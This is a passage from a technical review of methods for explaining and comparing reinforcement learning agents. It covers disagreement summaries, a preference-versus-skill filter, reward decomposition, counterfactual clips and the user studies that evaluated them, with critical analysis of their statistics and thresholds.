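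A tolerance on Q-values would remove this noise, but it could also remove the disagreements that matter. Since similar agents disagree only at near-ties, a generous tolerance would make them appear identical. Ignoring disagreements after which the agents reach similarly valued states, as last-state importance does, makes more sense. A developer could also run DISAGREEMENTS on two copies of the same agent and use the scores as a baseline for noise.

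Yao and colleagues count a state only if the agents behave differently there and this is likely to lead to different next states, or to the same next state with very different probabilities. If a car is already in the leftmost lane, for example, "move left" and "do nothing" may have the same effect, in which case they don't count the state.

Yao and colleagues' definition also covers policies that choose actions at random. Even when two agents favour the same action, they count as different if their probabilities of choosing it differ by more than a set threshold. For example, two agents may both favour braking, one with a probability of 99 per cent and the other with 51. Comparing only their favourite actions would show no disagreement, although the second agent fails to brake almost half the time. The threshold doesn't help with near-ties, because favourites at 51 and 49 per cent still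 count as different if they lead to different places. They accept this kind of approximation, arguing that real policies are often nearly deterministic.

A divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it handles both problems better. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use one to compare agents from separate training runs. They compute the divergence between the two agents' action probabilities in each state, then average it over the states the trained agents visit. The policies in their theory give each action a probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, so a higher α makes the choice more random.

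With α at 1, the two nearly indifferent agents above would each choose their favourite lane 52.5 per cent of the time. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which is zero for identical distributions, is 0.005. If one agent's Q-values for the two lanes were −12 and −15 and the other's were −15 and −12, the divergence would be about 2.7. DISAGREEMENTS counts both cases as disagreements and doesn't distinguish between them until it scores their consequences.

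Hussing and colleagues use this measure to train more consistent agents. Over 18 simulated control tasks, their method reduced the divergence between runs by two orders of magnitude without lowering performance. To summarize the differences, a developer could rank individual states by their divergence instead of averaging over them. Divergence measures only how different the choices are, so the ranking would also need a measure of what happens after each choice.

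### Steering angles instead of moves

Frogger has four moves and Highway has five, but a real car can turn its wheel to any angle, so two agents will almost never choose exactly the same one. Nearly every state would then meet the definition of a disagreement state, $\pi_1(s) \neq \pi_2(s)$, and the algorithm would branch at almost every step.

One remedy is to compare how far apart the actions are. *SR-Reward* (2025) does this for two agents that control a simulated robot hand opening a door, one trained on the true reward and the other on a reward inferred by an algorithm. The agents earned similar total rewards on average, so the paper also compared their actions. It gave both agents the same observations from 50 recorded trajectories and plotted each part of their actions side by side. The plots matched closely, which suggests that the agents behave alike.

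Agreement between two agents on somebody else's recordings is weaker evidence than it looks, because neither agent was in control and so neither could drift away from the recorded path. A steering difference of half a degree is too small to see in a plot, but after several seconds without correction it may put a car in the next lane. Large differences are also often harmless, as when one agent turns sharply and the other gently and both take the bend safely. A sensible threshold for counting two actions as different therefore depends on where the actions lead, which a developer would have to find out by running branches from a sample of states.

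### Situations that ten episodes miss

The summary can include a disagreement only if the simulation reaches it. If a situation occurs in 1 per cent of episodes, the chance that it appears in none of ten episodes is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. Swapping the agents' roles brings the total to twenty episodes, but if both agents reach the situation equally often, the chance of missing it is still about 82 per cent.

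Other comparisons of agents use far more trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) introduces a statistical test for deciding which robot policy is better. In one comparison of two simulated agents, it needed over 800 fewer trials than the existing test, so the existing test must have needed more than 800. Proving that one agent is better on average can take more data than collecting good examples. But ten episodes are too few even for collecting examples if the user is worried about rare events.

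Running more episodes takes little human effort, because no one has to watch them. With 300 episodes per leader, a one-in-a-hundred situation would very likely come up. But at 40 disagreements per episode, there would be 24,000 disagreements for only ten places in the two videos, so the rare situation would still need a high score to be shown. A developer who already knows which situations matter can start some simulations there, for instance with a child about to run into the road, but this doesn't help find situations that nobody thought of.

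The ranking also ignores how often a disagreement occurs. A standard result, the performance difference lemma, shows why frequency matters. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), a study of training agents from human preferences, uses it to work out how much each disagreement adds to a loss in performance. Applied to the user's reward and to two agents A and B that each fix one action per state, the lemma reads

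$$V^H(B) - V^H(A) = \sum_{s:\,A(s) \neq B(s)} n_B(s)\,\big[Q^H_A(s, B(s)) - Q^H_A(s, A(s))\big]$$

Here $n_B(s)$ is the average number of times B visits state *s*, with later visits discounted. $Q^H_A(s,a)$ is the user's total reward from taking action *a* and then following A. States where the agents agree contribute nothing, so the disagreement states account for the entire difference in the agents' value to the user.

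Suppose B's choice behind lorries loses a user 3 points each time and the situation comes up twice per trip, lowering B's value by 6 points per trip. Another of B's choices loses 100 points but comes up once in 100 trips, lowering the value by 1 point per trip. Ranking by stakes alone puts the rare disagreement first, though under the lemma the lorry disagreement has six times the weight. The user may well want to see the rare one anyway. Showing how likely each situation is, as Amir and Amir propose, would help her weigh it, and the algorithm could count occurrences as it runs if it could recognise similar states.

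### Recorded data and agents without Q-values

If no simulator exists, recordings of an agent's behavior can replace it. In a hospital, the old policy might be current medical practice, recorded in thousands of patient files. Yao and colleagues go through every recorded state and mark those in which the new policy would probably act differently. They cannot observe the new policy's results, so they estimate them using a model of the environment fitted to the data and attach a confidence interval. If the old policy's result lies inside that interval, the explanation describes the difference as unknown.

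They also let users name the outcomes they care about. A doctor choosing a treatment for low blood pressure may want to know how it affects breathing and mobility, even if the agent's reward covers neither. Each outcome gets its own comparison, so a gain in one cannot cancel out a loss in another, as it did at the junction.

Yao and colleagues present the result as text. Their software groups the disagreement states into regions that simple rules can describe, then lists the regions the new policy passes through and the change in each outcome. In a navigation task on a flat map, the explanation lists three regions where the new policy goes in a different direction, such as north instead of east. It also states that the new policy collects more reward but spends less time in the area where the user wanted to stay. They demonstrated the method on this task and on a toy problem with 11 states,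 both far simpler than a hospital. Recordings are also limited to the situations that the old policy got into. If the new policy leads patients into conditions that the recordings don't include, the estimates for those conditions are guesses.

Many agents don't learn Q-values. PPO, a widely used training algorithm, adjusts the policy directly and usually learns only an estimate of how good each state is. That estimate could replace the highest Q-value in last-state importance, which uses no other Q-value from the end states. If the user's reward is known, a better solution is to score both branches with it. The scores then need no normalising and can include rewards collected along the way. Solomon and colleagues trained six PPO agents on different preferences and evaluated all of them with a single reward function.

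*Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares four robotics policies using only their recorded movements, without any values. Each policy turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a simulated robot arm. The arm had to pick up a black bowl and put it on a plate. Ten tasks, 20 starting arrangements and three wordings of the instruction gave 600 set-ups. Each policy ran once in every set-up, which gave 3,600 pairs of runs by different policies from the same start.

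For each pair, Lin and colleagues measured the distance between the paths of the two grippers, matching points along the paths so that a difference in speed alone has little effect. The median distance was 1.2 centimetres when both policies succeeded and 3.8 centimetres when only one did. A ranking by distance would therefore tend to put failures at the top, much as last-state importance favours outcomes that both agents rate as poor. Lin and colleagues analyse the groups separately, and a summary could do the same by showing some clips where one policy fails and others where both succeed by different routes.

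Two policies aren't interchangeable just because their paths lie close together. Lin and colleagues compared each policy's path with its own path from another starting arrangement, and found that switching to a different policy still added a small distance, which varied from case to case. The measure also leaves out the gripper's orientation and force, so a policy that crushes the bowl could follow the same path as one that lifts it gently. Two of the four policies also choose their movements partly at random. With a single run per set-up, a developer can't tell whether a large distance comes from the policies or from chance, and would need to repeat the run before presenting that distance to a user as a difference between the policies.

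*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) approximates each policy with logical rules and measures the distance between the sets of rules. Two agents that worked together in a simulated warehouse became more alike as training went on. In a different game, two teammates with the same objective had rules that differed nearly as much as those of opponents, probably because they had divided the work, with each covering a different landmark.

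## Explaining a disagreement by skill, preference or reward

The cautious car may stay behind the lorry because it is bad at overtaking, or because its reward function heavily penalises close passes. A clip of the car doesn't show which explanation is right. Bad overtaking is a flaw whatever the buyer wants, and more training might fix it, whereas a heavy penalty on close passes will attract some buyers and put others off.

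*Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Gajcin and colleagues, tries to distinguish differences in skill from differences in preference. Agents differ in skill when one does the task worse, and in preference when both are competent but weigh objectives differently. Gajcin and colleagues object that earlier methods for comparing agents, including DISAGREEMENTS, treat every difference as one of skill. Their algorithm collects disagreements and keeps only those that seem to reflect preferences.

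### Three tests for a preference

Agents A and B disagree in state *s* and reach states $o_A$ and $o_B$, respectively, a few steps later. $V_A(s)$ is agent A's highest Q-value in state *s*, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The algorithm keeps a disagreement if it passes three tests.

1. The agents are confident in their choices:

$$\frac{\max \text{softmax}(Q_A(s)) + \max \text{softmax}(Q_B(s))}{2} > \alpha$$

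2. They value the starting state similarly:

$$|V_A(s) - V_B(s)| < \beta$$

3. They are similarly satisfied with where they end up:

$$|V_A(o_A) - V_B(o_B)| < \gamma$$

(This γ is a threshold, not the discount factor.) The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each Q-value and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. If one action's Q-value is much higher than the rest, its number is close to 1, and the algorithm treats that as confidence. Gajcin and colleagues suggest setting α between 0.8 and 1, and β and γ no higher than 0.1.

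Gajcin and colleagues reason that if two agents expect the same return, confidently choose different actions and end up in states they value equally, both have probably achieved what they were aiming for. If one agent values its end state much less, they attribute the disagreement to that agent's inferior ability.

The table applies the tests to the two disagreements ranked earlier, at the junction and behind the lorry. The end-state values and the Q-values for the lorry case are the same as before, and the other numbers are newly made up. At the junction, each agent rates the road it chooses 4 points above the other.

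| | Junction | Lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence (fast agent, cautious agent) | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.95, 0.98 |
| Average confidence, which must exceed 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Value of the starting state (fast, cautious) | 0.70, 0.65 | 0.60, 0.55 |
| Gap, which must be below 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Value of own end state (fast, cautious) | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.4 |
| Gap, which must be below 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Result | Keep | Discard |

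Last-state importance ranked the lorry first and the junction last. The filter ranks the junction first and the lorry last because it uses only each agent's rating of its own end state, so two opposed preferences never cancel out.

### The lane-merging test

Gajcin and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated three-lane road. The agent starts in the centre lane and must merge into the right lane, where another car drives straight ahead at a constant speed. It can slow down and merge behind that car, or speed up and merge in front. At each step, it speeds up or slows down by 10 per cent, turns the wheel 3 degrees either way, or does nothing. The reward is 1,000 points for a successful merge and −1,000 for a crash.

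The rest of the reward is a weighted sum of five terms, including progress along the road. A safety-oriented agent's reward gave progress no weight. For each of four higher weights, Gajcin and colleagues trained two agents for 100,000 steps and a third for 10,000, too few to learn the task. Changing the weight should produce preference differences, retraining with the same weight should produce none, and cutting the training short should produce skill differences.

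Each comparison ran for 1,000 episodes, with ten-step branches and thresholds of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The table gives the number of disagreements and, in brackets, how many passed all three tests.

| Weight on progress | Safe agent and agent with this weight | Two agents with this weight | Fully trained and undertrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 (0) | 2,910 (0) | 2,691 (0) |
| 2 | 2,779 (182) | 2,000 (0) | 2,001 (0) |
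| 3 | 2,464 (216) | 1,843 (0) | 2,006 (0) |
| 4 | 2,756 (927) | 2,000 (0) | 3,000 (0) |

The middle column shows that raw disagreement counts can be misleading. Two agents with the same reward and the same amount of training disagreed about as often as agents with different rewards. The filter removed all disagreements between the two matched agents and all those involving an undertrained agent.

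The zero in the top row of the first results column also looks right. The filter detected no difference in preference there, and the small change to the reward had not changed the agent's strategy. Gajcin and colleagues checked where each agent merged and how fast it drove. With a weight of 1, the agent still slowed down and merged behind the other car, as the safe agent did. At weights of 2 and above, the agents sped up and merged in front.

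The 927 disagreements may be limited evidence, because they could be a handful of situations repeated many times. Three of the twelve totals are exact multiples of 1,000, the number of episodes, and two more come within six of one. Both cars always start at the same speed and the other car never reacts, so many of the episodes may have been near-copies. The paper also reports only how many disagreements passed all three tests, so a reader can't tell how many each test ruled out.

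The final output is a sentence describing how A's end states differ from B's. The software compares each number in the state description using a paired t-test, and mentions it if the difference is statistically significant. In an example from Gajcin and colleagues, the safe agent "prefers" smaller values of *x* (the car's position across the road), *y* (its position along the road), *h* (its heading) and *v* (its speed), and larger values of *u* (its steering angle), than the aggressive agent.

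A lower speed and a position further back describe merging behind the other car, but the smaller *x* is more likely to mislead. If *x* grows towards the right lane, the sentence suggests that the safe agent prefers to stay out of that lane, although its reward function gives it 1,000 points for getting there. Its *x* may be smaller only because a slower car had not finished merging when the ten steps ran out. Near-copies of an episode would make this worse, because a t-test counts each one as independent evidence and can find trivial differences significant.

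Gajcin and colleagues did not test the sentence on people, and describing one policy by its differences from another may not help readers much. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) had people memorise a simple rule for moving through a maze and then predict another agent's moves from a decision tree. Complete trees gave the agent's action everywhere, while contrastive trees gave it only where it differed from the memorised rule. The complete trees generally worked better when they were no larger than the contrastive ones, and no worse when they were larger. Predicting moves is a different task from choosing an agent, and the analysis excluded 36 of the 87 recruits because they failed the practice questions. The result is still a reason to test contrastive sentences before relying on them.

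### Where the filter goes wrong

The lorry disagreement failed the third test, so the algorithm would classify it as a difference in skill. But the cautious car stays back to avoid the penalty for a close pass, which is clearly a preference. The filter omits that penalty because, like last-state importance, it uses only the end states.

If the third test also added the rewards collected along the way, it would mostly repeat the second test for any agent with accurate Q-values. For such an agent, the discounted rewards over the next ten steps plus the discounted value of the end state equal, on average, the value of the starting state. A developer could learn more by comparing this sum with the agent's own value for the starting state. An agent whose sum is regularly lower than that value is overestimating its own plans, which is closer to what people mean by a lack of skill.

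The second test can also discard disagreements that come from preferences. A cautious agent may rate dense traffic far below an open road because it prefers to leave room. If the fast agent doesn't rate dense traffic lower, their starting values there will differ by more than 0.1, and the filter will discard every disagreement in dense traffic. These are probably the clips a nervous buyer most wants to see.

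A more basic problem is that all three tests rely on the agents' own valuations. By this measure, an agent that wrongly rates a dead end at 0.9 is as satisfied as one that correctly rates an open road at 0.9. The tests detected the undertrained agents in the merging task, but they could miss an agent with more training whose wrong valuations look more plausible.

Some disagreements would pass a test for differing preferences even though the agents have the same goals. Two agents trained on the same reward might settle on different strategies that earn the same total, such as merging in front and merging behind. Each would be confident in its choice and expect a good outcome. The teammates analysed in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* may be an example, since they had the same objective but probably covered different landmarks. Gajcin and colleagues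 found no such false alarms in four comparisons of agents trained on the same reward, which is encouraging but a small sample.

The confidence measure is also flawed because it depends on the units of the reward. Behind the lorry, the fast agent's Q-values of −12, −15, −19 and −52 give a confidence of 0.95. Dividing every reward by 10 would not change the agent's choices, but its Q-values would become −1.2, −1.5, −1.9 and −5.2, and its confidence would fall to 0.44.

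With Q-values scaled to between 0 and 1, the first test becomes impossible to pass. The highest confidence an agent with five actions could reach is

$$\frac{e^1}{e^1 + 4e^0} \approx 0.40$$

which is half the suggested threshold. The paper states the scaling only for the state values used in the second and third tests, so the softmax presumably used raw Q-values. With raw Q-values, the test may be too easy. A lead of 2.8 points over the next-best of five actions always gives a confidence of at least 0.8, and 2.8 points is very little in a task where a merge earns 1,000. A developer could divide each agent's Q-values by a constant before applying the softmax, but then someone has to choose the constant.

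The formula also averages the two confidences. If A's confidence is 1.0 and B's is 0.61, the average is 0.805 and the disagreement passes the threshold, although B is not very sure of its choice. Requiring each agent's confidence to exceed the threshold separately would match the stated aim better.

Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the thresholds and propose learning them. A simpler change would be to sort the disagreements instead of discarding them. Those that fail only the third test could be listed as "possible blunders", since a buyer needs to know about them too.

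### One Q-value for each part of the reward

The filter can only guess at the reason for a choice because a Q-value lumps everything together. Reward decomposition keeps the parts separate. The developer splits the reward function into components with names, such as time and room, and the agent learns a Q-value for each. The ordinary Q-value is their sum:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

The agent still picks the action with the highest total. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, turned this technique, which others had used to speed up learning, into a way of explaining choices. They subtract the components of one action from those of another and draw each difference as a bar. Behind the lorry, the components might look like this:

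| | Time | Room | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast agent, overtaking | −10 | −2 | −12 |
| Fast agent, staying | −15 | 0 | −15 |
| Cautious agent, overtaking | −10 | −8 | −18 |
| Cautious agent, staying | −14 | 0 | −14 |

The fast agent predicts that overtaking will gain 5 points on time and lose 2 on room, while the cautious agent predicts a gain of 4 and a loss of 8. Both predict a gain on time, so they disagree because the cautious agent predicts a larger loss on room.

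The cautious agent's −8 could still mean two close passes at 4 points each or eight at 1 point each. Dividing each agent's close-pass component by its weight in that agent's reward function gives the number of passes the agent expects, ignoring discounting. If the cautious agent was trained with a penalty of 4 per pass and the fast agent with a penalty of 1, both expect two passes and differ only in the penalty, which is a difference in preference. If both were trained with a penalty of 1, the cautious agent expects eight close passes where the fast agent expects two, so it either overtakes badly or misjudges how its overtaking will go. Reward decomposition can therefore make the distinction that the filter got wrong, provided that the components are accurate and the developer knows the weights.

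A user could also apply her own weights to the expected minutes and passes, as in the driving table at the start. But the components are limited to those in the training reward, so if neither car's reward has a term for cyclists, the chart will have no bar for them.

With many components, the bars become hard to read. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which starts with the smallest set of advantages whose total outweighs that of all the disadvantages. Suppose the fast agent's reward also covered comfort and fuel, and overtaking gained 5 on time and 1 on comfort but lost 2 on room and 1 on fuel. Time alone outweighs the total loss of 3, so the explanation leaves out comfort. It then adds the fewest disadvantages needed to show why each advantage is in the set, preferring larger ones, so here it adds room. The user reads that the car overtakes to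 save time despite the close pass.

The software by Juozapaitis and colleagues can load several agents along with a recorded trajectory, step through the trajectory and show each agent's choice and components at every state. It already has most of what a tool for comparing agents needs, though they aimed it at practitioners and demonstrated it with case studies.

In one case, agents had learned to land a simulated spacecraft. The bars showed that near the landing pad, the agents' choices depended almost entirely on shaping rewards, which are extra points that developers add for things like low speed to help an agent learn. The penalty for crashing hardly mattered, although one would expect it to matter most there. Neither a score nor a clip of a good landing would have revealed this.

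### Components that describe no real agent

The separate Q-values can be wrong even if the agent performs well. In an architecture called HRA (Hybrid Reward Architecture), each component learns as if it alone will choose all the later actions. After an action, it updates its estimate towards

$$r_c + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_c(s',a')$$

where $r_c$ is the reward of that type just received, $s'$ is the next state and γ is again the discount factor. In the driving example, the time component would assume that the car will race from now on, and the room component that it will keep its distance from now on. The sum is too optimistic, and the bars describe two ways of driving that the car will never follow.

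Juozapaitis and colleagues showed the effect in a small grid world, where an HRA agent stood directly below a treasure chest and walked into the wall until time ran out. Its treasure estimates were sensible, but it also predicted gold from every action except the one that would collect the treasure and end the episode. The gold component calculated its estimates as if the agent would go for the gold next, while the treasure component calculated its estimates as if the agent would come back for the treasure.

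They fix this by using the sum of the components to find the action $a^+$ that the whole agent would take next, then updating every component towards $r_c + \gamma Q_c(s',a^+)$. They prove that this method converges to the best policy and the correct components for it when the problem is small enough to store every Q-value in a table.

This matters for the user studies below because those from 2022 and 2023 used HRA. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* argues that the components reflect the agent's true decision-making. They do in the sense that the agent adds them up to choose an action, but they may not match the rewards it later collects. The paper also found that an HRA agent on Highway earned about as much as an agent with a single Q-value, but this doesn't show that the bars are accurate.

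Mistaken components can still be informative if someone notices the mistake. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) showed an agent playing a simple strategy game to 124 people with no AI training. Each person saw reward bars, saliency maps, both or neither. Only the group that saw both described the agent's reasoning significantly better than the group that saw neither. When the groups were pooled, however, people who saw reward bars also did significantly better than people who didn't.

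The agent in that game expected heavy penalties for damaging its own side even when it chose to attack an enemy. It actually attacked its own side only when it had no other option. The error arose because the training method estimated the value of a policy that sometimes acts at random, and it stayed in the agent's estimates. Eight people pointed it out, all of them among those who had seen reward bars. They were a small fraction of that group, but the error matters because Gajcin and colleagues' filter relies on such estimates being correct.

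Many reward functions are written as one block of code with no named components. *TalkToAgent* (2025) has a language model rewrite such code into separate, named components. A developer can check that the components add up to the original reward, but it is harder to check that each name describes its component accurately. The agent's Q-values would still need to be split into the same components, which takes further training or simulation.

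Expected outcomes can also be divided by time. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) gives the expected outcome at each future step, so a user could see when the fast car is likely to make its close pass. The two kinds of division can be combined, though people may struggle to use a forecast. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025), people shown a 40-step reward forecast correctly picked an agent's goal from four options 34.9 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing.

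### Showing the path an agent rejected

Reward bars show what an agent expects, but not what happens on the road. *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023) introduced Contrastive Highlights, which shows the result of an agent's chosen action beside that of its second choice. The full paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023), renames the method COViz.

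The algorithm adapts DISAGREEMENTS to one agent. At every step, it forces the agent to take its second-best action once, lets it follow its own policy for seven more steps, then rewinds and continues with the agent's preferred action. It ranks the resulting pairs of paths by last-state importance. The ranking uses only one agent's values, so there is no need to put two agents' values on a common scale.

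When comparing agents, the second-best action may be the wrong alternative to show. Amitai and colleagues' software lets users choose a different rule, and a natural one would be to force agent A to take agent B's action. The clip would then show the effect of that one action when A chooses all the later ones. A disagreement clip mixes this effect with the effects of B's later actions. The performance difference lemma also separates these effects, because each of its terms compares A's action with B's, assuming A chooses every action after that.

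But changing one action often makes little difference. If the fast car has to stay behind the lorry for one step, it will probably overtake at the next, and the viewer will see the same manoeuvre twice, slightly later the second time. Amitai and colleagues had this problem on Highway when they chose states by the gap between Q-values. The agent had such a strong incentive to return to its original path that the two paths were almost identical. They suggest forcing a sequence of actions in future versions.

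### What people learned from bars and clips

The 2022 paper on policy summaries and reward decomposition tested both methods, with 127 people on Highway and 159 on Pac-Man. Participants saw states either chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or sampled at random from play, with or without reward bars. For each pair of reward components, such as speed and lane changes, they said which one the agent preferred or whether it was indifferent, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

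Reward bars improved people's answers in both environments. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man, and adding it to the bars brought no significant overall gain in either environment. The combination may have helped where an agent's preferences were close. One Highway agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and 55 per cent of people shown both bars and HIGHLIGHTS ranked these preferences correctly, against 44 per cent of those shown bars and random states. The confidence intervals overlap, so this evidence is tentative, though worth following up. Without bars, 26 per cent of people shown HIGHLIGHTS and 18 per cent of those shown random states ranked the preferences correctly, both below the rate for guessing.

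The researchers suspect that the task favoured the reward bars. In Pac-Man, the reward weights didn't show what an agent preferred, because there are so many ordinary pills that an agent may concentrate on them even if each is worth little. The researchers therefore worked out the right answers by watching the agents' actions and Q-values over several games. People with reward bars saw those Q-values, split into components, while the others had to infer the preferences from behaviour.

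Septon and colleagues tested Contrastive Highlights on Highway in two studies, with 90 and 50 participants. In the first, each person saw one type of explanation for three agents. In the second, each person saw all three types, one per agent. The full paper adds a control group to the first study and analyses 115 and 49 people after exclusions. It gives these average shares of correct answers:

| Explanation | First study | Second study |
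|---|---|---|
| Summary clips only | 0.31 | – |
| Contrastive Highlights | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Both together | 0.64 | 0.63 |

With either explanation alone, people were wrong more often than right, and the difference between the two was not significant. In both studies, people did significantly better with the combination than with either explanation alone. People always saw the combination last in the second study, so practice may have helped, but the first study did not have this problem and gave nearly the same figure.

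It isn't clear that the video caused the improvement. People who saw only reward bars got them just for the action the agent chose, while those who saw the combination also got them for the rejected action. The difference between the two sets of bars shows the trade-off. A fair test would give one group both sets of bars and no video.

In the second study, 57 per cent of participants ranked Contrastive Highlights first among the three types of explanation, so a developer who chose a display by user preference would have picked the one that produced the lowest scores. Some 53 per cent ranked the combination last, and one participant called it "too confusing". Satisfaction and confidence did not differ significantly between the groups in either study.

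These studies asked people which of two things one agent gives more priority, not which of two agents they would choose. A correct answer may not be enough for a buyer. An agent that earns 8 points for speed and 5 for changing lanes has the same order of priorities as one that earns 8 and 1, but the two will make different trade-offs. In the driving example, the choice depended on whether the user considers a close pass better or worse than losing 2.5 minutes, so the buyer needs to know how much extra time each car will take to avoid one. Reward bars for both agents in the same state come closest to giving that figure. A Contrastive Highlights clip shows what a close pass looks like, which may help her decide how many minutes she would give up to avoid one.

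## Whether people pick the right agent from disagreement summaries

Amitai and Amir tested disagreement summaries against a baseline of HIGHLIGHTS summaries in two experiments. People said which of two Frogger agents played better in one experiment and how two Highway agents differed in the other. Disagreement summaries helped a lot with Frogger and much less clearly with Highway.

### Choosing the better Frogger player

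Amitai and Amir trained three Frogger agents and averaged each one's score over ten games. The expert trained for 2,000 games and scored 110,000. The limited-vision agent also trained for 2,000 games but was worse at seeing oncoming cars, and scored 55,000. The mid-range agent trained for 1,000 games and scored 50,000. They deliberately used agents that could all play reasonably well. An earlier check had confirmed that HIGHLIGHTS summaries help people compare Frogger agents of very different skill, as they had with Pac-Man agents in 2018, but Amitai and Amir expected the summaries to fail when every agent was decent.

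Seventy-four people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Each was randomly assigned to one type of summary. Participants earned $3, plus 10 cents for every right answer. They had to pass quizzes on the game and on their type of summary, and could pause and replay the videos as often as they liked. Each person compared all three pairs of agents in random order, without being told that the same agent might appear more than once.

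People who saw disagreement summaries made significantly more right choices for every pair. The 2021 version of Amitai and Amir's paper gives the size of each effect as a rank-biserial correlation, *r*. To interpret it, pick one person at random from each group. Then *r* is the probability that only the disagreement viewer is right, minus the probability that only the HIGHLIGHTS viewer is right. If the groups' success rates are $p_D$ and $p_H$, then

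$$r = p_D(1-p_H) - p_H(1-p_D) = p_D - p_H$$

so *r* is simply the gap between the two success rates. Multiplying that gap by the difference in the two agents' scores gives the average number of points a user would gain per game by choosing with disagreement summaries instead of HIGHLIGHTS.

| Pair | Average scores | Gap in success rate | *p*-value | Points gained per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, limited-vision | 110,000 and 55,000 | 49 points | 0.000016 | about 27,000 |
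| Expert, mid-range | 110,000 and 50,000 | 49 points | 0.000017 | about 29,000 |
| Limited-vision, mid-range | 55,000 and 50,000 | 24 points | 0.018 | about 1,200 |

The disagreement group's 49-point lead means that at most 51 per cent of the HIGHLIGHTS group picked the expert, even if everyone in the disagreement group did. People shown separate summaries therefore did at best about as well as chance at telling the expert from an agent with half its score.

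The last pair is weaker evidence because the right answer is uncertain. The two agents' average scores over ten games each differ by only 5,000 points, and Amitai and Amir don't report how much the scores varied from game to game. A few lucky crossings could have put the agents in the wrong order. Choosing the wrong agent would also make little difference to a user.

Participants' comments suggest how the disagreement clips helped. One person preferred the path the expert was taking, and another thought the expert was making "slightly stronger moves" and getting further ahead. Because both frogs start from the same spot, viewers can compare how far each one gets, and in Frogger the one that gets further is usually the better player.

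### Naming the dominant trait in Highway agents

A road with no destination offers no such shortcut. The Highway agents all received a reward for avoiding collisions, but the rest of their rewards differed:

- ClearLane's reward favoured speed and distance from the nearest vehicle in front.
- SocialDistance's reward favoured distance from several of the closest vehicles.
- FastRight's reward favoured speed and driving in the rightmost lane, which is at the bottom of the screen.

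Amitai and Amir asked 45 people which agent in a pair showed more of a given trait, with two questions per pair. They took the correct answers from the agents' reward functions. Everyone saw both types of summary, in random order, so that they could say which they preferred. To keep the task manageable, the study paired FastRight with each of the other two agents but did not pair those two with each other. It left out that pair, ClearLane and SocialDistance, because both agents were rewarded for keeping their distance. The omitted pair was the most like a hard real choice, and the one where separate summaries were most likely to look the same.

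For FastRight and SocialDistance, people answered significantly better with disagreement summaries (*p* = 0.014). Amitai and Amir attribute this mostly to one bad HIGHLIGHTS video. All five clips of SocialDistance happened to show it in the bottom lane, which FastRight's reward favoured, so people did badly on one of the two questions.

They call this a coincidence, but it may partly reflect how the agent drives. A car in an outer lane has neighbours on only one side, so an agent rewarded for keeping away from other cars might often choose that lane. Viewers who thought SocialDistance preferred the bottom lane would then have described its behaviour correctly but received no credit, because the correct answer was based on its reward.

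On one question about ClearLane and FastRight, people did worse with disagreement summaries, though not significantly (*p* = 0.187). In some clips ClearLane had no vehicles in its lane, so it drove faster than FastRight and seemed less concerned about keeping its distance. Viewers apparently read the clip as a race again, which misled them here. ClearLane's reward would lead it to look for an empty lane, where it could drive fast without getting close to other vehicles.

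Ranking the clips by last-state importance may have made things worse. This measure can score a pure conflict of goals near zero, even though such conflicts would have shown the agents' traits most clearly.

These results don't fully support Amitai and Amir's conclusion that disagreement summaries are at least as useful as HIGHLIGHTS for showing differences in behaviour. One significant gain came mainly from a flaw in the HIGHLIGHTS video. A non-significant loss doesn't show that the methods are equal, because with 45 people, a moderate disadvantage could easily have gone undetected.

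The two experiments also don't test whether people can choose the agent that suits their own preferences, as a car buyer has to. In Frogger, everyone wants a higher score, so the same agent is better for every user. In Highway, people identified the agents' traits but didn't say which agent they would want.

### Preference and confidence

Most Highway participants found both methods equally beneficial. Among the rest, more said disagreement summaries were helpful and contained less irrelevant material, while HIGHLIGHTS summaries were more pleasing to watch. Neither experiment found a significant difference in satisfaction or confidence between the methods.

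For the Frogger pairs that included the expert, a 49-point gap in accuracy produced no detectable difference in how satisfied people were (*p* = 0.17 across the study).

The confidence result is less informative than it sounds because, in the 2021 version, Amitai and Amir compared confidence only among people who had chosen correctly. This leaves out the people most at risk, those who choose the wrong agent and feel sure of it.

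### The clips or the display

Disagreement summaries differed from the HIGHLIGHTS summaries in more than the choice of states. They showed both agents on screen together, while HIGHLIGHTS viewers watched a separate video of each. Amitai and Amir acknowledge this difference, which follows from the purpose of their method. The Frogger disagreement videos also played more slowly, which gave viewers more time to follow each move, although people in both groups could replay the videos.

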